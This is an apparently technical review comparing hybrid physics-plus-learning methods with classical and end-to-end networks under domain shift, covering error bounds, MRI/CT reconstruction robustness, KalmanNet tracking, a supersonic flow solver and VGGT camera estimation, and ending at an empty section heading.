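Some theorems about hybrids do concern accuracy. *Known-operator learning* means training a network in which some layers are fixed calculations from physics or signal processing. In *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds* (2019), Maier, Syben and colleagues analyse how errors pass through such a network.

Consider a calculation with two steps. The first has an error of at most 0.1, and the second can magnify differences in its input by a factor of up to 3. If the second step is also learned and has an error of at most 0.2, the total error is at most

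3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5

If the second step is a fixed calculation that is exactly right, its own error disappears and the limit falls to 0.3. If only the first step is such a calculation, the limit is 0.2. Maier and colleagues prove the same pattern for any number of layers. The errors add up, later layers can magnify earlier errors, and each exactly known layer removes its own term from the sum.

Lowering the maximum possible error doesn't necessarily lower the actual error, and Maier and colleagues say that they cannot predict the benefit of a known step before running the experiment. The analysis also concerns the largest error that may remain after training, so it doesn't directly guarantee accuracy on new data. They do report that a hybrid trained only on simulated images worked on data from a real MRI scanner and produced sharper images than the classical method, though this was a visual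 comparison.

Maier, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning*, extend the analysis to the expected error on test data:

expected squared error ≤ Σ A × (C²/n + κ p log N / N)

The sum includes only the learned layers. For each one, A measures how much later layers magnify its errors, and C²/n is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the layer has a limited size n. The other term increases with the number of trained parameters p and decreases with the number of training examples N. The constant κ depends on the type of layer. Known layers add no error of their own, but they can increase A for the learned layers before them.

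Maier and colleagues tested the formula on reconstructing CT images. Their hybrid keeps the classical algorithm and learns only a weight for each measurement. The alternative is a single learned matrix that converts the measurements directly into pixels. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the hybrid has 23,040 trained parameters and the matrix has 1.5 billion, 65,536 times as many.

The benefit in training data was much smaller than this ratio. The part of the error that shrinks with more data was 2 to 16 times as large for the matrix as for the hybrid, depending on the image size. At four of the five image sizes, the hybrid was more accurate with every number of training examples tested. The comparison rather favors the hybrid, because a single large matrix is a much weaker baseline than a modern reconstruction network.

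At the fifth size, 128 by 128 pixels, the matrix caught up after 2,048 training examples and reached a slightly lower error. Maier and colleagues suggest that the fixed design was unsuitable. It was developed for scans that leave out a whole range of angles, but the test scans had widely spaced views from all directions.

### If the fixed step is wrong

In both analyses, "known" means that the fixed calculation exactly equals the true one. The equations used in practice are often simplifications, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper. If a fixed layer is wrong, its error is added back into the sum. More training data does not reduce this error, as it does for a learned layer, because training cannot change a fixed layer.

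For example, suppose a fixed step doubles its input, but the correct factor is 2.2. For an input of 10, the output is 20 instead of 22, however large the training set. A learned layer before the fixed step might compensate by changing the 10 to 11. The output would then be correct in training and in any test under the same conditions. But, as with KalmanNet's misaligned sensor, the learned compensation would cause an error if a repair changed the true factor to 2.

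When only the inputs change, one bound from the 2026 analysis still applies because it holds for any distribution of inputs. The total error is at most the sum of the layers' errors, each multiplied by its magnification factor. An exact fixed layer therefore adds no error of its own on unfamiliar inputs, provided that its equation still holds for them. This is a reason to expect hybrids to tolerate some shifts better than end-to-end networks, but it does not guarantee the whole system's performance, because the learned layers' errors on the new inputs are unknown. The formula that relates those errors to the number of training examples assumes a fixed test distribution, so a pilot study on old data cannot establish the error after a shift.

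### Which guarantees survive a shift

The results differ in the property they prove, in the condition they need, and in whether a shift can break that condition:

| Result | Property proved | Main condition | Can shift break the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski rental with a prediction | Cost is at most 1 + 1/λ times the best cost | None on the prediction | No |
| Interval lemma | Edge values stay within the range of neighbouring averages | None on the network | No |
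| Complete flow solver | Density and pressure stay positive | A ratio stays below 1, checked in one simulation | Possibly, in a different flow |
| Plug-and-play method | Iterations approach a stationary point | Residual has L < 1 and is the slope of a function | Yes, if only training keeps L below 1 |
| Plug-and-play method under prior mismatch | Iterations approach a stationary point of the ideal objective | Mismatch errors have a finite total | Yes, if the mismatch persists |
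| Known-operator bound (2019) | Lower limit on the largest error after training | Fixed steps are exactly right | Yes, if the instrument or the physics changes |
| Known-operator risk estimate (2026) | Limit on the expected error | Fixed steps are exactly right and the test distribution is fixed | Yes |

Only the known-operator results directly bound the error of the final answer, and a domain shift can break their conditions. Convergence and physical admissibility are easier to guarantee, but neither implies accuracy. For example, Gueyffier's solver kept every density positive at flow speeds above those in its training data, even though the network made the error much larger at those speeds.

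Both unconditional guarantees are possible because a program can identify safe choices without knowing the right answer. The skier knows the prices, and the flow solver has access to the neighbouring averages at every step. An image classifier has no comparable way to guarantee a safe output, except by returning all 1,000 ImageNet labels for every photograph.

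## Image reconstruction under shift: three families compared

Most proofs about hybrids do not bound the error of the final answer, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a hybrid loses under domain shift. Classical algorithms, trained networks and hybrids can be compared fairly directly in image reconstruction, because all three can work from the same scanner measurements.

### The task and the scores

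An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies a few at a time, so recording only a quarter of them makes the scan about four times as fast. A CT scanner that takes X-ray projections from fewer angles exposes the patient to less radiation. In both cases, there may be too few measurements to determine the image. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that this can happen even without noise and with a perfect model of the scanner.

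Classical methods use a simple rule as the prior knowledge that makes up for missing measurements. Total variation (TV) minimisation seeks the image that fits the measurements and has the smallest sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 5, 5, 5, 9 has a total variation of 4, while a noisy version with values 5, 6, 4, 9 has a total variation of 8. The method therefore removes noise but keeps sharp edges, and works best on images made of flat regions.

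End-to-end and unrolled networks learn their prior knowledge from pairs of measurements and correct images. In a plug-and-play method, only the denoiser is trained.

The usual measure of accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

where the peak is the largest possible pixel value. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 30 dB means a typical error of about 0.03. A gain of 10 dB divides the mean squared error by ten, a gain of 3 dB halves it, and a gain of 1 dB reduces it by about a fifth. Another common score, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for a perfect copy.

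Both scores are averages over the whole image, so they are insensitive to small details. If a 320 by 320 pixel reconstruction with a PSNR of 30 dB also loses a lesion of nine pixels, each 0.2 brighter than its surroundings, the PSNR falls by only about 0.015 dB.

### Perturbations designed for the networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. In one test, a program searched for a tiny change to the image or the measurements that would alter the network's output as much as possible. Barely visible changes caused severe artefacts in three MRI networks' output and somewhat milder ones in a CT network's. Classical methods reconstructed the same altered images without such artefacts.

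These are adversarial examples, which Antun and colleagues acknowledge may seldom arise by chance. Their other two tests are closer to ordinary domain shift. They added playing-card symbols and letters to the scans to imitate small details such as tumours. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all these details, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them. Deep MRI, an unrolled network, reproduced them well, although its training images contained no letters or symbols.

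They also gave five of the networks more measurements than in training, which should make the task easier. Three produced worse images. MRI-VN, another unrolled network, stopped improving, and only Deep MRI continued to improve as a classical method would. But Deep MRI was also one of the networks most easily disrupted by the tiny adversarial changes, so stability in one of these tests is poor evidence of stability in another.

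### The same attack on every method

The comparison with classical methods was uneven because Antun and colleagues had designed the perturbations to disrupt the networks. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) searched for the worst perturbation separately for each method, including TV minimisation. The search is harder for TV because its output comes from a long optimisation, so they unrolled its steps to compute automatically how each small change in the measurements would affect the result.

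The study covered more than 25 networks, trained for tasks that included reconstructing handwritten digits, ellipses and MRI scans of knees. In every task, some of the networks were at least as robust as total variation (TV) minimization to perturbations designed for them. With moderate or strong random noise, the networks were more accurate than TV minimization.

Genzel and colleagues also ran TV on the perturbed measurements that had caused an unrolled network to produce false ellipses, and TV produced the same ellipses. The perturbation had therefore added a signal resembling real ellipses to the measurements, so the false ellipses were not due to a flaw in the network.

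Adding random noise to the training measurements greatly improved robustness. Without it, the error of an unrolled network on the digits rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the size of the measurements. Genzel and colleagues suggest that training without noise may have contributed to the earlier failures. It cannot explain all of them, because AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks, was trained with noise. Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable.

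Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, found a similar symmetry on ten knee images. Perturbations designed for a classical method greatly reduced its accuracy but only mildly affected a network, and vice versa. This resolves the apparent contradiction with Antun and colleagues but doesn't establish which method is the most robust, because a search can miss the worst perturbation and may come closer to it for some methods than for others.

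### Natural shifts in MRI

Darestani and colleagues also measured how four MRI methods cope with natural shifts:

- U-net, a plain end-to-end network.
- VarNet, an unrolled network and the most accurate of the four.
- ConvDecoder, an untrained network. It starts with random parameters and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements of one scan, so its only prior knowledge is its structure.
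- A classical method that builds the image from as few wavelets (small patterns of various sizes) as possible.

In one test, they trained the networks on knee scans from the public fastMRI collection and tested them on 18 knee scans from another collection, which had thinner slices and more noise. In a second test, they trained on knee scans and tested on brain scans, and the reverse. The third test used the 100 fastMRI knee images, out of 995, on which a fifth method did worst.

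In each test, all four methods lost a similar amount of SSIM, and the method that was best on familiar images usually remained the best. Scores out of distribution were close to a linear function of scores in distribution, as they are for classifiers on ImageNetV2. VarNet, which includes physics-based steps, was more accurate, but its SSIM did not drop less under shift.

Surprisingly, methods without training data lost as much as the networks. Darestani and colleagues point out that they had tuned these methods' settings, such as the weight on the wavelet penalty, on the original images. In two of the tests, another likely reason is that the new images were harder to reconstruct. The second knee collection had thinner slices, which give noisier measurements, and the 100 selected images contained more fine detail. If the classical method would have done equally badly after retuning on the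 new images, its loss came from their difficulty, and little of the networks' loss came from the shift away from their training data. These two tests can't separate the explanations, since neither included a classical method tuned on the new images. In the test with knees and brains, Darestani and colleagues compared each method's scores on the same images after training or tuning it on knees and on brains, so harder images cannot explain the losses.

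The averages also leave out some failures of the trained networks. VarNet was particularly sensitive to the lower resolution of the measurements in the second knee collection, so Darestani and colleagues corrected the resolution by hand before comparing the methods. On some brain images, both knee-trained networks left in artefacts caused by the missing measurements, while ConvDecoder was more stable.

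The methods ranked the same on small details as they did overall. On 22 knee images in which experts had marked real abnormalities, VarNet reconstructed the marked regions most accurately, followed by U-net, ConvDecoder and the classical method. But even good networks can lose an important detail. Darestani and colleagues cite a fastMRI competition image in which every competing network missed a torn meniscus.

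### A plug-and-play method on unfamiliar images

Darestani and colleagues did not test a plug-and-play method. Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, compared one with TV, first on simulated CT scans of images 28 pixels square. The denoiser was a small network with eight layers. Abo Oraig trained three copies on handwritten digits and three on pictures of clothing, and tuned both methods on images like the denoiser's training set. The TV method kept pixels between 0 and 1, as the denoiser did. The table shows the plug-and-play method's average advantage over TV in dB, with 20 angles and moderate noise:

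| Test images | Denoiser trained on digits | Denoiser trained on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | +3.36 | +1.44 |
| Letters | +1.72 | +0.38 |
| Clothing | −3.13 | +2.17 |
| Shepp–Logan phantom | −4.55 | −0.05 |

With its denoiser trained on digits, the hybrid had less than half of TV's mean squared error on digits. But its error was about twice TV's on clothing and nearly three times TV's on the phantom, a standard artificial test image made of ellipses.

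The denoiser trained on clothing shows that prior mismatch caused the failure, not the plug-and-play algorithm. Tuning had selected the same settings for both denoisers, so the two hybrids differed only in the denoiser's learned parameters. None of 45 combinations of settings brought the digit denoiser up to TV's accuracy on clothing, even when Abo Oraig judged them on the test images themselves.

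About 90% of the hybrid's extra error, compared with a version of TV without limits on pixel values, was in aspects of the image that the measurements helped to determine. In the earlier two-pixel example, by contrast, a mismatched denoiser caused an error that the measurements could not reveal. The tuned algorithm stopped after five iterations, before the measurements had fully corrected those aspects of the image, but running it longer made the result worse. After 400 iterations, the hybrid was 5.8 dB below TV on clothing and 6.8 dB below it on the phantom. The denoiser lacked the constraints that convergence proofs require.

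The hybrid was fairly tolerant of moderate errors in the measurement matrix, which describes the scanner, but not of a denoiser trained on very different images. When the assumed projection angles had random errors of typically 4°, its lead on digits over the TV version without pixel limits shrank from 3.86 to 2.98 dB.

### Missing and false lesions

A reconstruction can also contain errors that matter to a doctor but hardly affect PSNR. *Hallucinations* are realistic-looking details that an algorithm wrongly adds or removes. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that hallucinations become more likely as a scanner takes fewer measurements.

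To measure this, Abo Oraig added small bright blobs, or "lesions", to the test images. The detection score is the share of images in which the lesion's location stands out more from its surroundings with the lesion than without it, so 0.5 is chance. A false lesion is a lesion-like blob in the reconstruction that is absent from the original. For one size and brightness of lesion, the results were:

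| Denoiser's training images and test images | Method | Detection score | Lesion contrast kept | False lesions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, tested on digits | TV | 0.90 | 65% | 0.01 |
| | Plug-and-play | 0.69 | 28% | 0.00 |
| Digits, tested on clothing | TV | 0.92 | 74% | 0.09 |
| | Plug-and-play | 0.82 | 99% | 0.43 |
| Clothing, tested on clothing | TV | 0.90 | 55% | 0.03 |
| | Plug-and-play | 0.75 | 22% | 0.01 |

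On familiar images, the hybrid had the higher PSNR but removed most of the lesion's contrast. A denoiser trained on ordinary digits is unlikely to preserve an extra blob. On clothing, the denoiser trained on digits added false lesions to many images. The 99% contrast there may include some of this false contrast, so it does not necessarily show that the hybrid preserved the real lesions.

The difference in false lesions depends on whether TV limits pixel values. Without limits, TV produced only 0.03 false lesions per image. With limits, it produced more than the hybrid for the smallest, faintest type of lesion (0.48 against 0.38), but fewer for the other seven types.

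Abo Oraig also tuned the hybrid for detection instead of PSNR. On digits, this raised its detection score to 0.92, about the same as TV's, but its PSNR fell below TV's and it produced 0.32 false lesions per image. With this denoiser, no setting matched TV on all three measures.

### Real CT slices

The advantage on digits mostly disappeared on real chest CT images. Abo Oraig trained the denoiser on 8,960 slices and tested the hybrid on one slice from each of 40 other patients, under nine conditions that combined three angle counts with three radiation doses. The hybrid's PSNR ranged from 0.93 dB below that of a well-tuned TV method to 0.33 dB above it, and its SSIM was lower than the TV method's in eight of the nine conditions.

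The methods ranked differently on lesion detection than on PSNR. Detection of added lesions was better with the hybrid than with TV in all nine conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in six. But the hybrid was never significantly better than filtered back-projection, a simple classical method with no learned parts. Filtered back-projection also gave better detection than TV in every condition, even though it had the lowest PSNR of the methods.

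False lesions showed no consistent pattern on the real slices. The largest usually appeared in the same place whichever method Abo Oraig used, so noise or missing angles probably caused them. On artificial images of ellipses, rectangles and stripes instead of CT slices, the hybrid's PSNR was 0.11 to 0.75 dB below TV's. This deficit was much smaller than in the tests with digits and clothing, even though such flat shapes favour TV.

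These results come from one small denoiser, and a stronger one might do better. Abo Oraig also made several analysis choices after seeing results. In an early comparison, the hybrid was 0.85 dB below TV at the full dose with 60 angles. Tuning on 20 slices instead of 6 and starting from a better initial image reduced the gap to 0.17 dB. Abo Oraig discloses these changes, but small differences between the methods on real slices are still weak evidence that one is better.

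### Adapting the denoiser or broadening its training

If a mismatched denoiser causes the loss, a few images from the new domain might be enough to repair it. Xu and colleagues tested this on blurred photographs of faces, using denoisers first trained on microscope images of breast tissue. Under this extreme shift, one of their two denoiser designs reached only 11.5 dB on the faces, compared with 31.4 dB when trained on faces.

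They compared two ways of continuing the training on a few faces. The usual one minimises the squared error. The other, *proximal matching*, uses the loss

1 − exp(−distance² / 2γ²)

which is close to 1 for any output far from the correct image. With a small γ, the network does best by choosing a likely image instead of an average, as the classical step that the denoiser replaces would. For the earlier pixel that is 0 in 60% of clean images and 10 in the other 40%, the squared error favours an output of 4. Under the new loss with γ = 1, an output of 4 has an average loss of almost 1, and an output of 0 has a loss of only 0.4.

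The table shows the PSNR of the deblurred faces. Design A is a network that is by construction a valid version of the classical step, and design B is one only if its parameters meet a further condition:

| Faces used for adaptation | A, squared error | A, proximal matching | B, squared error | B, proximal matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 11.5 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 25.0 |
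| 5 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 15.2 | 25.2 |
| 25 | 27.9 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 30.3 |
| 50 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 30.5 |

Ordinary training on one face made both designs perform worse than they did without it. Proximal matching did better than ordinary training throughout, and with 50 faces it came within about 1.3 dB of a denoiser trained on faces from the start. The comparison is harder to interpret for design B, because its proximal-matching version also had a penalty that encouraged the further condition. Xu and colleagues obtained similar results when enlarging small images.

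Adaptation needs clean images from the new domain, which in a hospital would mean some full-length scans. Xu and colleagues report no classical scores for these tasks, so we cannot tell from their results whether an adapted denoiser beats a classical method.

More varied training data could reduce the need for adaptation. Darestani and colleagues propose larger and more diverse collections for MRI networks, but did not test this. For classical methods, they expect a few images from the new domain would be enough to retune the settings. Abo Oraig's denoiser trained on clothing transferred much better to digits and the phantom than the digit denoiser did to clothing and the phantom, which gives some indirect support for varied data. But with only two training sets, the reason could be variety, or clothing might resemble the phantom more than digits do.

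### Why the studies disagree

In the MRI tests, the best method usually stayed the best, but in the tests on digits and clothing, the plug-and-play method's lead of 3.4 dB became a deficit of 3.1 dB. One likely reason is that the shifts in the MRI tests were smaller. Two collections of knee scans have much in common, and even knee and brain scans share the scanner's physics and many kinds of edge and texture. Digits, however, are nearly black and white, while clothing has many shades of grey. On letters, which resemble digits, the plug-and-play method kept about half of its lead and the ranking did not change.

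The learned components also differ in that the MRI networks were trained on the complete reconstruction task, while the plug-and-play denoiser was trained only to remove noise. Neither study tested a plug-and-play method and an end-to-end network under the same shift, so the difference between their results is not evidence that end-to-end networks are more robust than hybrids.

The comparison also depends on the score used. Darestani and colleagues compared methods mainly by SSIM. On clothing, Abo Oraig's digit denoiser was about 3 dB below the TV version without pixel limits in PSNR, but almost equal to it in SSIM (0.675 against 0.680). The reversal would have looked like a tie in SSIM alone. The hybrid would still have lost a large advantage, since its SSIM on digits was 0.94, against 0.74 for TV.

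## Comparisons in tracking, fluid simulation and camera geometry

None of the image reconstruction studies described so far tested a plug-and-play method and an end-to-end network under the same domain shift. In tracking, researchers have compared hybrids with classical filters and end-to-end networks on the same data, and they have made similar comparisons for recovering camera positions from photographs. In fluid simulation, a recent study compares a hybrid solver with and without its network.

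### Tracking with wrong equations

Revach and colleagues also trained an end-to-end recurrent network, which estimated the state directly from sensor readings, to find out what KalmanNet gains from its fixed equations. Both networks learned from 20-step runs of a simple linear system. On new runs of the same length, the end-to-end network's mean squared error was about 26% above the optimum. On 200-step runs, its error was about 100 million times the optimum, while KalmanNet's error stayed within 1% of the optimum.

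The equations account for only part of KalmanNet's advantage, because the end-to-end network received raw readings instead of the differences that KalmanNet uses. Using those differences as input had been enough to fix another network that failed on the same long runs.

Revach and colleagues then gave KalmanNet and the classical filters a wrong equation of motion. In the linear system, the true motion differed from the equation by a rotation of 10 or 20 degrees. KalmanNet had half the error of the classical filter and came close to a filter with the right equation. It compensated less well on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection. With a crude approximation of the equations and moderate sensor noise, the extended Kalman filter had 4.8 times the error it had with accurate equations, and KalmanNet had 2.2 times that baseline. At the lowest noise level, the factors were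 7.5 and 6.5, so the learned gain hardly helped.

The equations can also be wrong because they describe continuous motion in discrete steps. In a test of this on the Lorenz system, the extended Kalman filter had three times KalmanNet's error. A network that used the equation of motion but learned the whole correction had more than 700 times KalmanNet's error, and the end-to-end network diverged.

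In the last experiment, the filters had to locate a Segway robot from recordings of its odometer alone. If positions are in metres, the typical errors were about 13 metres for KalmanNet, 19 for the classical filter and 102 for the end-to-end network. Adding up the odometer readings also gave an error of about 19 metres. The test used a single 277-second stretch of the same drive as the training data, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

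Except for the longer runs, these tests involved little domain shift, because the networks trained on data from the system they later tracked, as in the test with the misaligned sensor. The classical filters had no such training, although Revach and colleagues tuned the filters' noise variances.

The end-to-end network was also a weak baseline by current standards. Oh and colleagues tracked a point moving in a circle, with training runs of 40 steps and test runs of 80. A plain recurrent network had 67 times the optimal error, while Mamba, a newer end-to-end sequence network, had an error 28% above the optimum. Their hybrid Blind-KalmanNet, which learns the motion as well as the gain, had an error 13% above the optimum and used seven times as many parameters as Mamba. This was an easy test of longer runs, because a point moving in a circle keeps returning to familiar positions. Still, much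 of the gap in the older experiments may be due more to the choice of network than to the lack of equations.

*TrackDiffuser* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced more of the filter. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible answer in many small steps. It starts from the state that the equation of motion predicts and uses recent readings to generate its estimate, without a model of the sensor. On recordings of the same robot, prepared differently, its mean squared error was 38% lower than KalmanNet's and 69% lower than the classical filter's. The test set was again small, with three stretches of 40 steps.

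He and colleagues also tested a shift in the fixed part of the hybrids. They trained both hybrids with an accurate equation of motion and then ran them with a cruder one, as an engineer might to save computing time. Every method lost accuracy, including the classical filter, and TrackDiffuser lost the least. The comparison didn't include an end-to-end tracker, so it doesn't show whether using the equation at all was an advantage.

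### Tracking after the noise changes

A change in the sensor noise after training is a domain shift for a learned gain. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Falcon, Mortada and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of KalmanNet that also estimates its own error. The variant tracked an object moving along a line while the standard deviation of the sensor noise jumped from 0.35 to 1.75 at step 75.

One copy of the network had trained on runs with the same jump. Two others had trained only on runs with constant noise, at two different levels each. The table gives the mean squared error shortly before and after the jump. It also gives the ratio of the actual squared error to the filter's own estimate of it, which should be 1:

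| Filter | Error, step 70 | Error, step 80 | Ratio, step 70 | Ratio, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, correct noise level | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Classical, noise level fixed at 1 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Network trained on the jump | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Network trained on noise of 0.6 or 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| Network trained on noise of 0.19 or 1.91 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

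Before the jump, all three networks matched the optimal filter. Five steps after it, the two networks trained without jumps had about 2.4 times the error of the one trained with them, and slightly more error than the classical filter with the wrong noise level. The error estimates from these two networks were also too low, which matters when a navigation system uses those estimates to weight the filter's output.

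Falcon and colleagues conclude that accuracy stays close to the optimum. This fairly describes periods of steady noise, because the learned gains eventually settle near the right values even after an unfamiliar jump, but it does not describe the steps just after the jump.

A larger change did far more damage. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* used a real robot's path with artificial position readings, and raised the variance of their noise 500-fold halfway through each test. No filter received notice of the change:

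| Filter | Mean squared error | Updates during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, old noise variance | 0.38 | 0 |
| KalmanNet, unchanged after training | 8.2 | 0 |
| KalmanNet, retrained at every step | 0.77 | 22,200 |
| KalmanNet, retrained when a monitor detects a problem | 0.09 | 10,705 |

The classical filter and the unchanged KalmanNet were equally out of date, but KalmanNet's error was 21 times as large as the classical filter's. So a hybrid can be less robust than the classical algorithm it was built from. On the Lorenz system, the unchanged KalmanNet was also less accurate than the extended Kalman filter at all four noise levels after an unannounced change in the motion noise.

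Retraining at every step reversed most of the loss of accuracy on the robot's path, but KalmanNet was still less accurate than the classical filter. Retraining only when the monitor detected a problem reduced the error to about a quarter of the classical filter's. However, the monitor had been trained on examples of the same type of change, and the test did not include a classical filter that re-estimates its own noise variances. In the study's linear simulations, classical filters that were given the time of the change, and were either given the new values or re-estimated them, were more accurate than the self-adapting hybrid. An engineer who can measure the new noise level is therefore probably better off entering it in a classical filter.

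### A flow solver with its network switched off

The network in Gueyffier's solver for supersonic flow has 1,404 parameters. It sets the neighbours' weights in each slope estimate and scales the slope down within the safe interval. With the network switched off, the solver uses the ordinary weights and the largest safe slope. The mesh, the time step and all other calculations stay the same, so any difference in error must come from the learned values.

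Comparing a solver with and without its network can still be misleading if the solver is poor without it. Gueyffier therefore also compared the solver with its network switched off to the same solver using a standard classical formula for scaling slopes.

The network trained on 12 flows past obstacles in a channel, at Mach 2 and Mach 3 (two and three times the speed of sound). The table shows changes in error, measured against a solution on a finer mesh. The last column follows from the two before it:

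| Obstacle | Speed | Network off, against classical formula | Network on, against network off | Network on, against classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step from the training set | Mach 2 | −42% | +9% | −37% |
| Step of unseen height and position | Mach 3 | −19% | −38% | −50% |
| Block ("unseen topology") | Mach 3 | +15% | −29% | −18% |
| Step from the training set | Mach 4 | −35% | +90% | +23% |
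| Step from the training set | Mach 5 | Not tested | +81% | Not tested |

No negative density or pressure occurred in any of these flows, even where the error nearly doubled.

The gains came under fairly mild shifts. The unseen step's height and position both lie between values in the training set. The label "unseen topology" is doubtful, because four of the 12 training flows also had blocks, and each of the test block's dimensions appears among them. Only the tests at Mach 4 and 5 went outside the range of the training data, and there the network made the results worse.

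It is harder to explain why the network raised the error on a flow from its own training set (by 9% in the results table, 11% in the text). Gueyffier suspects that training reduced a different quantity from the final error, because doubling the length of training made the result on this flow worse.

Gueyffier concludes that the learned values transfer to new shapes but not to new speeds. This is plausible, since the network's input is only a cell and its neighbours, and a new obstacle can produce familiar local patterns. But both successes were at Mach 3 and all three failures involved the same step, so the step's shape could also explain the failures. Testing that step at Mach 3 would help to separate the two explanations.

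There are other reasons for caution about the exact percentages. Gueyffier reports that the direction of the effect varied with the random seed on two of the four kinds of test, but doesn't say which two. In the closing section, Gueyffier also claims a gain on in-distribution tests and at an unseen Mach number, which the paper's table contradicts.

Nearly all of the effect, good and bad, came from the weights on the neighbours. With only these weights active, the error on the unseen step fell by 38.4%, compared with 3.2% with only the learned scaling. Gueyffier infers that keeping the scaling within a safe interval does not reduce accuracy. This is likely for the scaling, but the weights have limits too, and the study did not test a network without these limits.

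Changing the mesh also shifts the domain, because the differences between neighbouring cells become larger or smaller. On the unseen step, the network reduced the error by 38% at the mesh size used in training, by 21% on a mesh with a quarter as many cells, and by 12% on one with four times as many.

On the unseen step, adding the network takes less computing time than refining the mesh to reach the same accuracy, but at Mach 4 it would waste time. The solver took 52 seconds on the step without the network and 69 with it, though elsewhere the paper puts the extra time at 16%. A run on a mesh refined once took 416 seconds. The paper gives two figures for the resulting drop in error, a factor of about 4 and a factor of 2.21. Matching the hybrid's accuracy by refinement alone would take about 106 seconds on the first figure and 180 on the second.

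### Camera positions from photographs

Structure from motion means working out where each photograph of a scene was taken and where the points it shows lie in three dimensions. The classical method finds the same points in several photographs, estimates their positions by triangulation, and then refines the cameras and points together by *bundle adjustment*. The program calculates where each point should appear in each photograph. A point that should be at pixel (100, 200) but is at (103, 204) has an error of 5 pixels. The program adjusts the cameras and points to make these errors as small as possible overall.

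Hybrids such as VGGSfM use networks for tasks like matching points but keep bundle adjustment. In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could do without this geometry almost entirely. VGGT has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on many public datasets with known 3D structure. It takes up to hundreds of photographs and, in under a second, outputs the camera positions and the distance and 3D position of every visible point.

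VGGT, an end-to-end network, scored 85.3 for camera position accuracy on Re10K, a public collection of property videos. VGGSfM v2, a hybrid, scored 78.9 and was slower. The two systems also differ in their networks and training data, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the geometry.

Wang and colleagues found that adding geometric calculations to VGGT still improved its results. Running bundle adjustment after VGGT often helped substantially, and this combination performed best overall. A simpler calculation locates a point from the camera's position and the distance to the point along a known line of sight. Applying it to VGGT's camera and depth predictions was more accurate than using the 3D points that the network predicted directly.

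More recent work still combines learned and classical methods. In *VGGT-μ* (2026), a lightweight network estimates the relative positions of pairs of cameras, and a program combines the confident estimates into a first set of positions. Classical steps then triangulate points, run bundle adjustment several times and discard points that fit badly. The roles are reversed from KalmanNet, with the network producing a complete estimate and the equations correcting it. The equations can remove the network's errors if the first estimate is close enough and the points are matched correctly.

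There is less evidence about unfamiliar scenes. Wang and colleagues show VGGT recovering plausible depth from an oil painting, from two photographs that do not overlap, and from a scene with repeated textures. DUSt3R, an earlier network, reconstructed the painting as a slightly distorted flat surface and failed on the two photographs. Wang and colleagues chose these few examples themselves, and they compare VGGT with another network rather than a classical method. Still, the pair without overlap shows a limit of the classical method, because bundle adjustment needs points that appear in both photographs, while a network can estimate the layout from what scenes usually look like.

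Internet photo collections can also contain pictures that don't belong to the scene. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025) proposes versions of VGGT that use the network's internal signals to reject such pictures. *Learning Global Camera Poses from Noisy View-Graphs for Structure from Motion* (2026) puts VGGT's limit at about 200 photographs, so very large collections are also a problem.

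### Sutton's argument

In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. Sutton's examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, systems with built-in human knowledge did better at first, but systems based on large-scale search or learning later overtook them. VGGT fits this pattern well. Its designers replaced most of the geometry with a large network trained on a great deal of data, and it beat the hybrids.

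One reply is that successful networks contain human knowledge too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in the same year about convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. VGGT weakens this reply because it is a fairly standard transformer, the type of network behind language models. It does not refute the reply, because its layers alternate between processing each photograph separately and processing all of them together, and Wang and colleagues report that this arrangement considerably improved its performance.

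The benefit of bundle adjustment is a stronger reply to Sutton's claim, at least for now, because adding the geometry back would not improve the results if learning had made it redundant. But Sutton's claim is about the long run, and a later network may leave nothing for bundle adjustment to correct. Bundle adjustment is also the kind of method Sutton favours, since it uses extra computation to search for a better answer. Its only built-in knowledge is the equations for how a camera forms an image.

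The argument also depends on a supply of data, which can take a lot of computation to produce. When Gueyffier trained a network for the mesh with four times as many cells, each training example required a classical solution on an even finer mesh. The network therefore had only one flow to learn from, and the solver was less accurate with the network than without it. More computation could produce more examples, but most of it would go to running the slow solver that the network was meant to replace. More examples may also not be enough, since tripling the data at the original mesh size made the results somewhat worse. Gueyffier suspects that the network was too small to benefit.

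### When structure costs performance

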